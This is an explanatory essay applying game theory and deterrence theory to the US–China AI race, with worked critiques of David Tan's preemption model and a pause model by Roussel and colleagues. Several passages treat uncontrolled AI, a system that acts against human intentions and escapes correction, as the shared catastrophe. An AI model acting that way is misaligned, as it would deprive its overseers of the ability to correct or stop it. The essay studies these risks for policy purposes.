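# Mutual destruction and unknown triggers in the US–China AI race

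## Deterrence, arms races and the two meanings of a trigger

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and each treats the other as its chief rival. Many people who study this race, and some who run companies in it, think it could end in catastrophe for both countries. People could lose control of an AI system, meaning that it acts against human intentions and they can no longer correct or stop it, or the rivalry could turn into a war. The race continues despite these risks, and game theory and deterrence theory suggest how this can happen without either government being foolish or badly informed. They also suggest why the threat of mutual ruin, which many strategists credit with preventing nuclear war, may do less to restrain the AI race.

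When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, both spoke of the danger of AI. Xi wanted the two countries to prevent its security risks and keep it under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* quotes a speech at the Asia-Pacific summit there in which Trump also urged caution but rejected any "globalist" regulation of the technology. Only days earlier, Washington had stepped up its efforts to keep China away from the technology behind AI, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported.

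The developers face the same tension. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called for a slower pace in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it may simply leave it to authoritarian powers. Trump rejected slowing down, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, quoted in Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). By October the American developers Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had backed some kind of slowdown, but neither government seemed willing to follow, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026).

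### How close the two countries are

Most estimates put China between six and nine months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range from four to 14. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a similar figure for late 2026, but suggests adding about two months because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months before release. The leading American laboratories also have roughly 16 times as much computing power. Chinese laboratories make up part of the difference by learning from American work, for instance through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind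 without such help. The lag may already be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that tighter rules on renting chips and new defences against distillation could stretch it to nine months. However, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record, and Caixin Global (2026) reported 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index. These percentages measure performance rather than time, so both sets of figures can be right, because a model may score almost as well as its rival and still need half a year to catch up.

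Half a year matters a great deal to anyone who expects the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate every rival. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said of the American lead that "every month counts" (80,000 Hours, *China's AI runs on American chips*). The expectation rests largely on superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how such a system might break through cyber defences and disable an enemy's command and control, or speed up science and industry until its owner outgrew everyone else. A lead could also grow over time, since a model that writes software on its own can help to build its successor. All of this is conjecture, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal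 lead in models would become military domination, and why factories, energy and alliances should suddenly count for so little. The Modern War Institute essay also cites the scholar Jeffrey Ding, who points out that technologies such as electricity took decades to spread and that the ability to absorb them often mattered more than inventing them. But a government that is unsure of gaining a decisive advantage may still race for one if it thinks that it is possible and that its rival is pursuing it.

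### Two games

The simplest way to see how two sensible governments could end up in a bad race is to assume that each can either restrain its AI development or race. Each cell in the table below lists the US payoff first and China's second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| US races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

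If China holds back, the United States gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, and since the table is symmetrical, the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 1, although both would have got 3 by holding back. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. Talking doesn't solve it, because even if Washington fully believed a Chinese promise to hold back, the United States would still get more by racing.

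Now change one payoff, the reward for racing while the other side holds back, from 5 to 2.

Assurance game:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China restrains itself, the United States now prefers restraint too, because restraint scores 3 and racing scores 2. If China races, the United States still does better by racing. This is an assurance game, in which each player prefers restraint if the other is restrained and races only if it fears the other will. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

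Let *p* be the probability Washington assigns to China holding back. Restraint is then worth 3*p* to the United States, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above one half. Now suppose that falling behind means living under a rival with a decisive strategic advantage, so that the payoff from restraining alone drops from 0 to −8. Restraint is then better only if *p* is above 0.9. Both governments still like mutual restraint best, but a one-in-five chance that the other will cheat is enough to make each of them race.

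The 5 would fall to 2 if someone could impose a penalty of 3 on a country that raced alone. Fear of the prize itself would have the same effect. If the winner faced a one-in-five chance of a disaster worth −10, the average value of winning would be 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10, which is 2. But this calculation overstates how much the fear of catastrophe deters racing, because the danger remains when the other side races. A disaster that engulfs both countries harms the one that held back as much as the one that caused it, so holding back offers no protection unless joining the race makes the disaster more likely. The next section covers David Tan's race model, in which a worse catastrophe does not slow the race.

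Outsiders cannot easily tell which game the two governments are playing. Trump's remark about winning fits the prisoner's dilemma, and Xi's appeal for joint prevention fits the assurance game, but a government in an assurance game that distrusts its rival will race just as hard as one in a prisoner's dilemma. The remedies differ, because good information about the other side may be enough in an assurance game, whereas a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs.

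### The security dilemma

Trust is hard to build partly because of the security dilemma. When one state takes steps to protect itself, another may see them as a threat and respond with steps of its own. Both can end up less safe, even though both wanted only to be safe.

Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI down only by as much as their lead over China allows, so he wants that lead to be as large as possible. For an American who worries about safety, controls on chip exports are a way to buy time. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, however, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, as quoted by the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Straits Times reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures when Washington announced its latest controls in November.

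It is also unclear when the United States would feel safe enough to stop. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the researcher Zilan Qian says she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody seemed to have a clear answer, and she infers from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". If so, China can expect the controls to continue whatever it does, which gives it little reason to hold back.

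AI makes matters worse because building a data centre reveals much less about a state's intentions than building a coastal fort, which can't be used to attack a country across the sea. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. To tell them apart, an inspector would need access to a country's military and economic secrets, which few governments would allow.

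### Deterrence and mutual assured destruction

If trust is lacking, threats may take its place. Deterrence means keeping someone from acting by making them expect to lose more than they would gain. In the first table, it lowers the 5 enough to make racing alone a bad choice.

A threat deters only under certain conditions. The other side has to know which act is forbidden. The threatening state must be able to detect the act and identify who did it, because a state that expects to go undetected has nothing to fear. The penalty must be credible, which requires both the means to carry it out and a plausible willingness to accept the consequences. The last condition, which people tend to forget, is assurance that a state that complies won't be punished. A government that expects punishment either way has little reason to comply.

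These conditions apply to attacks on AI projects as well as to the projects themselves. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers how a state could avert a preventive attack, meaning one intended to stop its AI programme from gaining a dangerous capability later. It could protect its facilities so well that an attack seems pointless, threaten to retaliate, or offer reassurance, such as by being more open or sharing technology. Retaliation requires knowing who attacked. Everyone would notice a missile strike on a data centre, but a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination might never be traceable to a government.

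The best-known form of deterrence is mutual assured destruction (MAD), which arose with nuclear weapons. In this standoff, each side can destroy the other even after being attacked first, so neither gains by attacking. This ability to retaliate is called second-strike capability.

Suppose two states keep all their missiles in silos whose positions the other side knows. A surprise attack that hit every silo would disarm the victim and leave the attacker unharmed. In a crisis, each state then has a reason to strike first, and a further reason if it suspects its enemy is thinking the same thing. Now suppose each state moves some of its missiles to submarines that nobody can find. An attacker could still destroy the silos, but the submarines would destroy its cities in return, so it would gain nothing by striking first. Waiting is also much safer, because a state that is attacked later can still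 retaliate.

This account makes nuclear deterrence sound tidier than it was. The Cuban missile crisis, discussed below, shows how unclear the triggers could be. Still, a large nuclear attack is unmistakable, and a submarine fleet that would survive it makes the threat of retaliation credible.

AI might weaken this arrangement. The Modern War Institute essay raises the possibility that advanced AI could detect submarines from tiny disturbances in the sea, which would remove one of the pillars of MAD. But it adds that the same technology could help the side that is hiding, for instance by running swarms of underwater drones that imitate a submarine. The political scientist James Fearon, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI will ever make a disarming strike reliable, because the attacker could not rehearse it under real conditions and the defender could add decoys,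 move its forces at random or take its systems off the network. I find no test that could settle the matter, but I think Fearon's point about rehearsal is strong, since a single surviving submarine would be enough to ruin the attacker.

Leaders may not see it that way in a crisis. Mueller stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whatever its true state. Miles Brundage, a third contributor, warns that a state which thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first.

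A more basic difference is how ruin would come about. Under MAD, ruin is the penalty for a forbidden act, and it happens only if someone decides to launch. With AI, the forbidden act itself could cause ruin without anyone choosing it, and nobody knows how far development can go before that happens. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal examined in a later section, would have states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for unilateral AI dominance.

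### The two meanings of a trigger

People who write about the AI race use "trigger" for two different things. One is a conflict trigger, the event that would lead one state to attack another. The other is a catastrophe threshold, the point in AI development beyond which disaster follows, whatever anyone intends.

Imagine two anglers on a frozen lake where the fishing gets better further out. The ice may break and drown them both, or one of them may lose his temper and attack the other for getting too far ahead. If he has announced that he will fight anyone who passes a certain red flag, but nobody has measured the ice, both men know the conflict trigger but not the catastrophe threshold. If they have drilled holes and learned exactly where the ice gives way, but he has only warned his friend not to go "too far", they know the catastrophe threshold but not the conflict trigger.

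A red line is a limit that a state declares or implies, with a threat attached to crossing it. Even a perfectly clear red line may be in the wrong place. If AI development causes a catastrophe before reaching the line, a threat that both the US and China take seriously will not save them. If development would still be safe well past the line, they may fight over a harmless step.

Governments can make a conflict trigger clearer because it depends on their own decisions. They can announce a red line, explain it in private or negotiate over it, although a leader may not know in advance what would drive him to attack. The catastrophe threshold is outside their control. Researchers might find evidence of where it lies, but that evidence would be less conclusive than actually crossing it.

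It may even be hard to notice that a rival has reached a dangerous level of AI capability. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive traces on paper filters, yet some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the test had happened. According to the Modern War Institute essay that recounts this episode, there will probably be no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence. Neither side is likely to know exactly when the other has it, and even the developers may recognise it only slowly.

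The best policy depends partly on whether the unknown conflict trigger or the unknown catastrophe threshold is more dangerous. In the Kreps collection, Sarah Kreps worries most about a long period in which states miscalculate because they are unsure of each other's capabilities. She argues that a faster and more transparent race could therefore be safer. Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument is strongest when the main risk is an unclear conflict trigger, since a shorter period of confusion leaves less time for a mistaken attack. It is much weaker when the main risk is an unknown catastrophe threshold, because moving faster leaves less time to find out where that threshold is.

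## A model in which a worse catastrophe does not slow the race

David Tan published *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. In his model, two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Both know that the system may cause a catastrophe that would harm them equally. Tan finds that each may deploy it anyway, even when it expects to lose by doing so, and that a catastrophe ten times worse would not deter it. He calls this preemption, by which he means that a state deploys its own system before its rival can, without attacking the rival.

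The paper draws on the theory of real options, which treats an investment as something its owner can put off. Someone who owns an oil field can leave the oil in the ground until the price becomes clearer, and the harder the price is to predict, the more valuable it is to be able to wait. By that reasoning, two governments facing a technology as unpredictable as AGI should wait, and Tan wants to explain why they speed up instead.

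### Leading and following

The model has five main quantities:

- *V* is the value of the prize, meaning everything a safe AGI would bring.
- *I* is the cost of deploying it.
- *D* is the cost of a catastrophe to each player.
- *S* is the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second.
- *p* is the chance that the AGI is safe (Tan writes π).

The first player to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. If the system is safe, the leader keeps its share of the prize, which is 1 − *S*. If the system is unsafe, both players suffer the catastrophe. The leader pays *I* in either case, so on average it gets

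(1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

and the follower gets

*SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

The follower saves the cost of deployment, but it bears the catastrophe in full even though it deployed nothing. To find the point at which a player doesn't care which role it has, Tan sets the two payoffs equal:

(1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I* = *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

The term (1 − *p*)*D* appears on both sides and drops out. That leaves (1 − 2*S*)*pV* = *I*, or

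*V* = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*p*)

If the prize is worth more than this, leading is better than following. The formula does not contain *D*, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect when the players deploy, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. The formula holds only while *S* is below one half, because a follower who got half the prize without incurring *I* would have no reason to incur it to come first.

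### The suicide region

A player might also ask whether deploying is worth it at all. For that, the leader's payoff has to be above zero, which requires

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*p*)

This break-even threshold does contain *D*. The worse the catastrophe, the bigger the prize must be to offset the risk. Tan's suicide region lies between the two thresholds, where the prize is large enough to make leading better than following but too small to make deployment worth the risk.

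Suppose that deployment costs 10, the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), the AGI has an even chance of being safe, and a catastrophe does 100 in damage to each player. Leading beats following once the prize is worth 10 / 0.5 = 20, but deployment breaks even only when the prize is worth (10 + 50) / 0.5 = 120. The table shows the results for a prize worth 50, both with this catastrophe and with one ten times worse.

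| | *D* = 100 | *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Prize at which leading beats following | 20 | 20 |
| Prize at which deployment breaks even | 120 | 1,020 |
| Leader's payoff when *V* = 50 | −35 | −485 |
| Follower's payoff when *V* = 50 | −50 | −500 |
| Each player's payoff if nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

In both columns the leader does 15 better than the follower, so both players want to deploy first, though both would be much better off if neither deployed. The suicide region runs from 20 to 120 in the first column and from 20 to 1,020 in the second. The lower threshold is 20 in both, so the players are no more eager to deploy in the second column, but there is a wider range of prizes for which they deploy even though it is a losing bet.

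The width of the region is the break-even threshold minus the lower one. Tan's Proposition 3 reverses the subtraction, which gives a negative number that falls as *D* rises, although his proof shows that he meant the reverse. His condition for the region to exist also contains a slip, because it includes *V*, which appears in neither threshold. The correct condition is *D* > *SI* / ((1 − 2*S*)(1 − *p*)). In a winner-take-all race, any risk of catastrophe is therefore enough to create a suicide region.

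Waiting would help both players a great deal. Tan assumes that *p* rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly, according to *p* = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the research time and λ is the rate of learning. If the first stretch of research brings *p* to 0.5, another stretch of the same length brings it to 0.75. With a prize of 50 and a catastrophe of 100, the leader would expect to gain 2.5 instead of losing 35, and the follower's expected loss would fall from 50 to 25. Neither player waits, because each expects the other to use the time to get ahead.

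Even a player that waited until deployment broke even would deploy too early from a wider point of view, because it would ignore the harm to the other side. Tan imagines a planner who adds both players' payoffs and so counts the catastrophe twice. In the first column of the table, this planner would deploy only for a prize of at least 220. The true threshold should be higher still, since a global catastrophe would also harm countries outside the race.

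*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds the same basic pattern in a model of companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Once the number of firms passes a critical point, they keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that they do so "because other firms are racing", and that a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. The agreement between the two models is useful because Tan's players choose only when to deploy, whereas these firms also choose how careful to be. But both models assume that staying out of the race offers no protection, so they are not independent evidence for it.

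### Players who trust only themselves

So far both players have agreed on how safe the AGI is. Tan then lets each believe that its own system is safer than its rival's. For a race in which the winner takes everything, the advantage of leading over following becomes

*p*(own) × *V* − *I* + *D* × (*p*(own) − *p*(rival))

The last term, which Tan calls the saviour premium, is the expected loss from catastrophe that a player believes it would prevent by reaching AGI before a more careless rival. Suppose Washington gives its own AGI a 0.6 chance of being safe and China's a 0.4 chance. With *D* at 100, the premium is 20, which exceeds the deployment cost of 10. Washington would then deploy even for a prize of zero, because it would expect to lose 50 by leading and 60 by letting China lead. With *D* at 1,000, the premium is 200.

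Once the players trust themselves more than each other to build AGI safely, the prospect of catastrophe speeds up the race. The player that fears catastrophe most has the strongest reason to hurry. If Washington and Beijing each believe their own AGI would be safer, both will rush to prevent the other from causing a catastrophe, even though they cannot both be right.

Tan finds this attitude among the heads of AI companies. He cites Amodei's case for staying at the frontier to influence safety standards, Elon Musk's founding of xAI as a corrective to other developers, and Sam Altman's view that AGI led by the United States is the only hedge against authoritarian versions. Altman's argument fits the formula less well because it is mainly about who would control AGI and much less about whether anyone could control it.

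The premium can also be negative, a case Tan does not explore. Suppose Washington thinks that its own AGI has a 0.5 chance of being safe but that a Chinese one would have a 0.6 chance, perhaps because China would deploy later and have more time for testing. Washington would then deploy only for a prize above 40 if *D* is 100, and above 220 if *D* is 1,000. The size of the catastrophe therefore cancels out only if the danger is exactly the same whoever deploys. With even a small difference in either direction, *D* affects the decision, and when *D* is very large, that effect can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

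### Nuclear weapons and warning shots

Tan contrasts this race with the nuclear standoff, in which the cost of catastrophe does restrain the players. He gives a first strike the same kind of payoff as deployment, with *p* now the chance that it destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can retaliate. The difference is that a state that holds its fire survives, so he sets the payoff from waiting at zero. A strike is then worthwhile only if

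*V* > (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*

With the numbers used above, the prize would have to exceed 120 when *D* is 100 and 1,020 when *D* is 1,000. Secure retaliatory forces make the strike even less attractive by reducing *p* towards zero. At *p* = 0.01 and *D* = 1,000, the prize would have to exceed 100,000.

In *The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026), an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan writes that nobody would build an ordinary product with a 50% chance of exploding, but states will accept such odds when the prize is supremacy and the alternative is defeat. Mutual assured destruction is then "no longer a deterrent; it is merely a baseline condition". He thinks Washington and Beijing are already in the suicide region.

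The nuclear formula is the same as the break-even formula for AI when *S* is zero. Tan gets different results because he assumes that a state that waits will be left in peace in the nuclear case, but that its rival will deploy in the AI case. Neither assumption always holds. A government convinced that enemy missiles were about to launch would expect ruin whether it waited or not, so the fear of ruin would restrain it much less. A government that trusted its rival not to deploy AGI would avoid the catastrophe by waiting. Nuclear weapons are different because second-strike forces give both sides a reason to wait and let each see that the other has the same reason. Tan is right that AI has no obvious equivalent, but the shared danger alone does not produce his result.

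Tan applies the same reasoning to "warning shots", meaning disasters serious enough to frighten governments but not to destroy them. His examples include a trading system that sets off a worldwide financial collapse and an electricity model that cuts power to hospitals to balance the grid. He predicts that a warning shot would do little to bring the two sides together, contrary to what many people expect, because it would mainly raise the players' estimate of *D*, which cancels out. If each side thinks its own system is the safer one, a warning shot would even speed up the race.

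This seems too pessimistic. A disaster would probably also lower the players' estimate of *p*, and this effect does not cancel out. If they came to think their AGI had only a one-in-four chance of being safe, the threshold for deployment would rise from 20 to 40. That would stop a race for a prize of 30, though not for one of 50. A disaster could also convince each government that the other was frightened enough to stop. Tan allows that a severe enough shock might lead governments to change the payoffs, as his own remedies would.

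### Two ways to change the payoffs

The first remedy is to make the leader pay a penalty that the follower does not. Tan proposes that anyone who wants to deploy AGI should first hand over a large sum to an independent custodian, either in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond, and lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. The penalty appears only in the leader's payoff, so it doesn't cancel. If *L* is its size, the threshold for deployment becomes

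*V* = (*I* + (1 − *p*)*L*) / ((1 − 2*S*)*p*)

In a winner-takes-all race, the penalty *L* must be twice *D* to raise the threshold to the planner's level. With *D* at 100, a penalty of 200 raises the threshold from 20 to 220. A much smaller penalty would still help, since any penalty above 30 stops the race when the prize is worth 50.

Tan proposes that a developer without a certificate should lose the money whether or not a disaster follows, but the formula multiplies the penalty by 1 − *p*, as if the developer lost it only when the AGI turned out to be unsafe. If the loss is certain, a deposit of 100 has the same effect in this example as a deposit of 200 under the formula.

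Tan admits that no company or state could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and that a player who expects to win the world may consider even a huge deposit worth paying. He therefore thinks the idea best suits severe but survivable accidents. A more basic problem is that he relies on a regulator to hold the deposits, but his players are sovereign states. A court can enforce an escrow agreement against Anthropic or OpenAI, but no authority can enforce one against both the US and Chinese governments. Any penalty would have to come from the rival government or from an agreement that both had chosen to accept.

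The second remedy is to share the prize. Tan takes up the idea of a windfall clause, an agreement made in advance that whoever profits enormously from AI will hand part of the gains to others. This raises *S*, and coming second then hurts less. Given a prize of 50 in the example, a follower's share above 30% is enough to stop the race. To reach the planner's threshold, the share has to be

*S* = (1 − *p*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *p*)*D*)

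which comes to about 45% when *D* is 100 and 49.5% when *D* is 1,000. However terrible the catastrophe, the follower never needs more than half.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, an earlier paper that models competing firms, found that a windfall clause can often make everyone safer and better off when no clear leader has emerged, and that firms gain most from joining when the competition is most dangerous. A player that is already well ahead has less reason to join, because it would expect to give more away and is less worried about coming second. If Washington thinks its lead of about seven months is secure, the best time for this kind of bargain may be passing.

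It would also be hard to make the winner keep its word. The race is worth running at a loss only because the winner might dominate everyone else, and a state that dominant could refuse to pay. Military supremacy is also harder to share than money. The clause is most believable when AGI brings mainly economic gains, but in that case the winner-takes-all assumption is already doubtful.

### How much the winner would take

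Tan sets *S* close to zero because he expects the first AGI to give its owner overwhelming superiority. His results depend heavily on this assumption. If the follower got 20% of the prize without any treaty, the threshold for deployment would rise from 20 to about 33. If it got 40%, the threshold would be 100, and nobody would race for a prize of 50. The suicide region would still exist, but it would begin at a much larger prize.

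Several researchers doubt that the winner would take nearly everything. *Against Racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether victory would let the winner dominate the losers completely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes the view that espionage could make any lead short-lived. Chinese laboratories already learn a good deal from American models, so some of the winner's gains seem likely to spread to the loser. But a government that wrongly expects total victory or total defeat will still behave as Tan predicts.

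A prize that large would probably come with greater danger. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence could give one state a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, since otherwise rivals would have time to catch up or step in. Such rapid growth would also leave researchers little time to learn how to control the superintelligence. Tan's model treats *V* and *p* as separate numbers, so a player can imagine a bigger prize without making the AGI any less safe. If Katzke and Futerman are right, the winner is most likely to lose control of its AI in the same scenarios where it would take everything.

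In another respect, Tan's equations understate the incentive to race. A follower whose rival deploys a safe AGI gets *SpV*, which is zero at worst. But in his Lowy Institute article, Tan writes of defeat and lost sovereignty, which most governments would count as a heavy loss. If living under a dominant rival lowered the follower's payoff by another 20, the threshold in the example would fall from 20 to zero, and both states would race even for no prize. Fear of a dominant rival may matter more than the hope of winning, especially in Beijing, which would be the follower if nothing changed.

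### If the rival might hold back

The biggest gap in the argument is that the lower threshold does not depend on the last row of the first table, in which nobody deploys and both players get zero. Each of Tan's players assumes the other will deploy, so they compare leading only with following, not with a world in which neither side builds AGI.

Replacing that certainty with a probability shows how much depends on it. Let *q* be the chance that the rival will deploy if you hold back. In a race where the winner takes everything, waiting then costs *q*(1 − *p*)*D* on average, and deployment is the better choice if

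*V* > (*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*

The next table gives this threshold for the same example as before.

| Chance that the rival deploys if you hold back | *D* = 100 | *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 30 | 120 |
| 50% | 70 | 520 |
| 0% | 120 | 1,020 |

Only the first row reproduces Tan's result. With a prize of 50 and a catastrophe of 100, a player races if it thinks the rival is more than 70% likely to deploy. With a catastrophe of 1,000, that threshold rises to 97%. So a worse catastrophe slows the race unless each side is almost certain that the other will deploy regardless.

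Katzke and Futerman give an example that depends on the same point. In it, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also believes that if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will, leading either to a loss of control or to Chinese dominance, which Washington considers equally bad. A government that wants above all to survive would then build. If it thought there was only a 5% chance that China would go ahead, it would hold back. They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game described earlier.

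*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, calculates when mutual restraint can hold. If building AI costs nothing, restraint can hold once the chance of catastrophe exceeds *W* / (*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from a catastrophe. At such odds, a player who trusts its rival to stay out gains nothing by entering alone. For someone who considers catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough. In a reply to a reader, the author adds that the case for restraint is even stronger if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, since joining the race would then add to the danger.

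By the same test, a player in Tan's suicide region prefers to stay out if it trusts its rival to stay out, because every prize there is below the break-even threshold. Mutual restraint could therefore last throughout the region, provided each side believed in it. Tan says that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. Within the region they might work anyway, since a believable promise lowers *q*. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that a company that convincingly commits to more safety and less speed gives its competitors a reason to slow down. Above the break-even threshold, promises are much less useful, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

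Tan notes that the race sped up in 2024 and 2025 just as experts were warning of the danger, and his chart places the present contest inside the suicide region. But nobody has measured *V*, *D* or *p*, and the race could also have sped up because governments thought the danger was small. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They also cite a US congressional commission that called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. If their reading of China is correct, American policymakers who assume that Beijing will deploy regardless may be creating the race they fear.

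Better information about the rival would therefore help, though perhaps only for a time. Tan expects that monitoring of computing power and independent safety audits could calm the race while one side is clearly unable to deploy, because the leader would know it had time for safety work. Amodei's plan to slow down by as much as the American lead allows depends on this. As the follower catches up, however, each side would learn from the same monitoring that the other was nearly ready, and the one about to lose might rush out an unsafe system. Tan proposes combining monitoring with a share of the prize for whoever comes second.

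## A model in which fear of catastrophe makes both states pause

In Tan's model, both states race no matter how bad the catastrophe would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also models two states and a catastrophe that would ruin both, but it finds that if the catastrophe is bad enough, each state does better to pause even when its rival races. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. However, the equations are simple enough to check, and they show why the paper disagrees with Tan.

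### The choice between racing and pausing

Each state decides once whether to race or pause, and the contest ends when one of them builds superintelligence. The model has four main quantities:

- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- *C* is the cost of uncontrolled AI. A catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states, and *C* can be much larger than 1.
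- Δ is the frontrunner's lead in capability, which includes computing power, research progress and wealth.
- σ is the uncertainty about who will succeed. When it is small, even a slight lead decides the race.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their equations one of the two states always builds it, so σ only measures how much luck matters.

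A state that races accepts a 15% risk that its system, if it comes first, will escape control. The figure is a rough estimate from surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses brings its own risk down to zero but gives up some speed. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

If only one races, racing is worth an extra 0.15 of capability. A state's expected payoff is then

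(chance of winning) × (*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*) + (chance of losing) × (*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*)

where *s* is the chance that its own system is safe and *r* is the chance that its rival's is. Each is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

### Two equal states

Suppose that neither state is ahead, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and σ is 0.1, a value Roussel and colleagues use in their charts. If both states make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins 82% of the time. The table gives one state's payoff for each combination of choices.

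| | Payoff | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.6949 − 0.1226*C* | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.1824 − 0.1226*C* | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.425 − 0.15*C* | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer a mutual pause, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is 5, each state wants to do what the other does, which makes it an assurance game. When *C* is 10, pausing is better even against a rival that races, though only slightly.

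The appendix to the paper gives the exact points at which a state changes its mind. Let *Q* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let *B* be 0.15/σ. A state pauses alongside a rival that pauses if

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15)(1 − e^(−*B*))*Q* − 1

and it pauses even against a rival that races if

*C* ≥ (0.85*W* / 0.15)(e^*B* − 1)*Q* − 1

For two equal states, these thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86.

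### When one state is ahead

When one state is ahead, the two have different thresholds, because the frontrunner has less to gain from cutting corners than the laggard does. The next table compares a race between equal states with one in which the frontrunner would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice.

| Outcome | Equal states | Frontrunner wins 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | *C* below 1.59 | *C* below 0.97 |
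| Assurance game | 1.59 to 8.86 | never |
| Only the laggard races | never | 0.97 to 3.66 |
| Both pause | above 8.86 | above 3.66 |

Both states race when they fear catastrophe less than losing. If they fear catastrophe somewhat more and neither is far ahead, they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause only if it expects the other to pause too. If the frontrunner is confident enough to be careful but the laggard sees a chance to overtake, only the laggard races. In the example, cutting corners raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to 33%. When both fear catastrophe enough, they pause without needing to trust each other.

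A clear lead therefore makes a mutual pause easier to reach in one respect. The frontrunner will pause whatever the laggard does once *C* passes 0.97, and the laggard, knowing this, will also pause once *C* passes 3.66. Between equals, a pause without trust requires a *C* of almost 9. But a careful frontrunner may tempt a less fearful laggard to race, which is the danger American critics of a slowdown usually have in mind.

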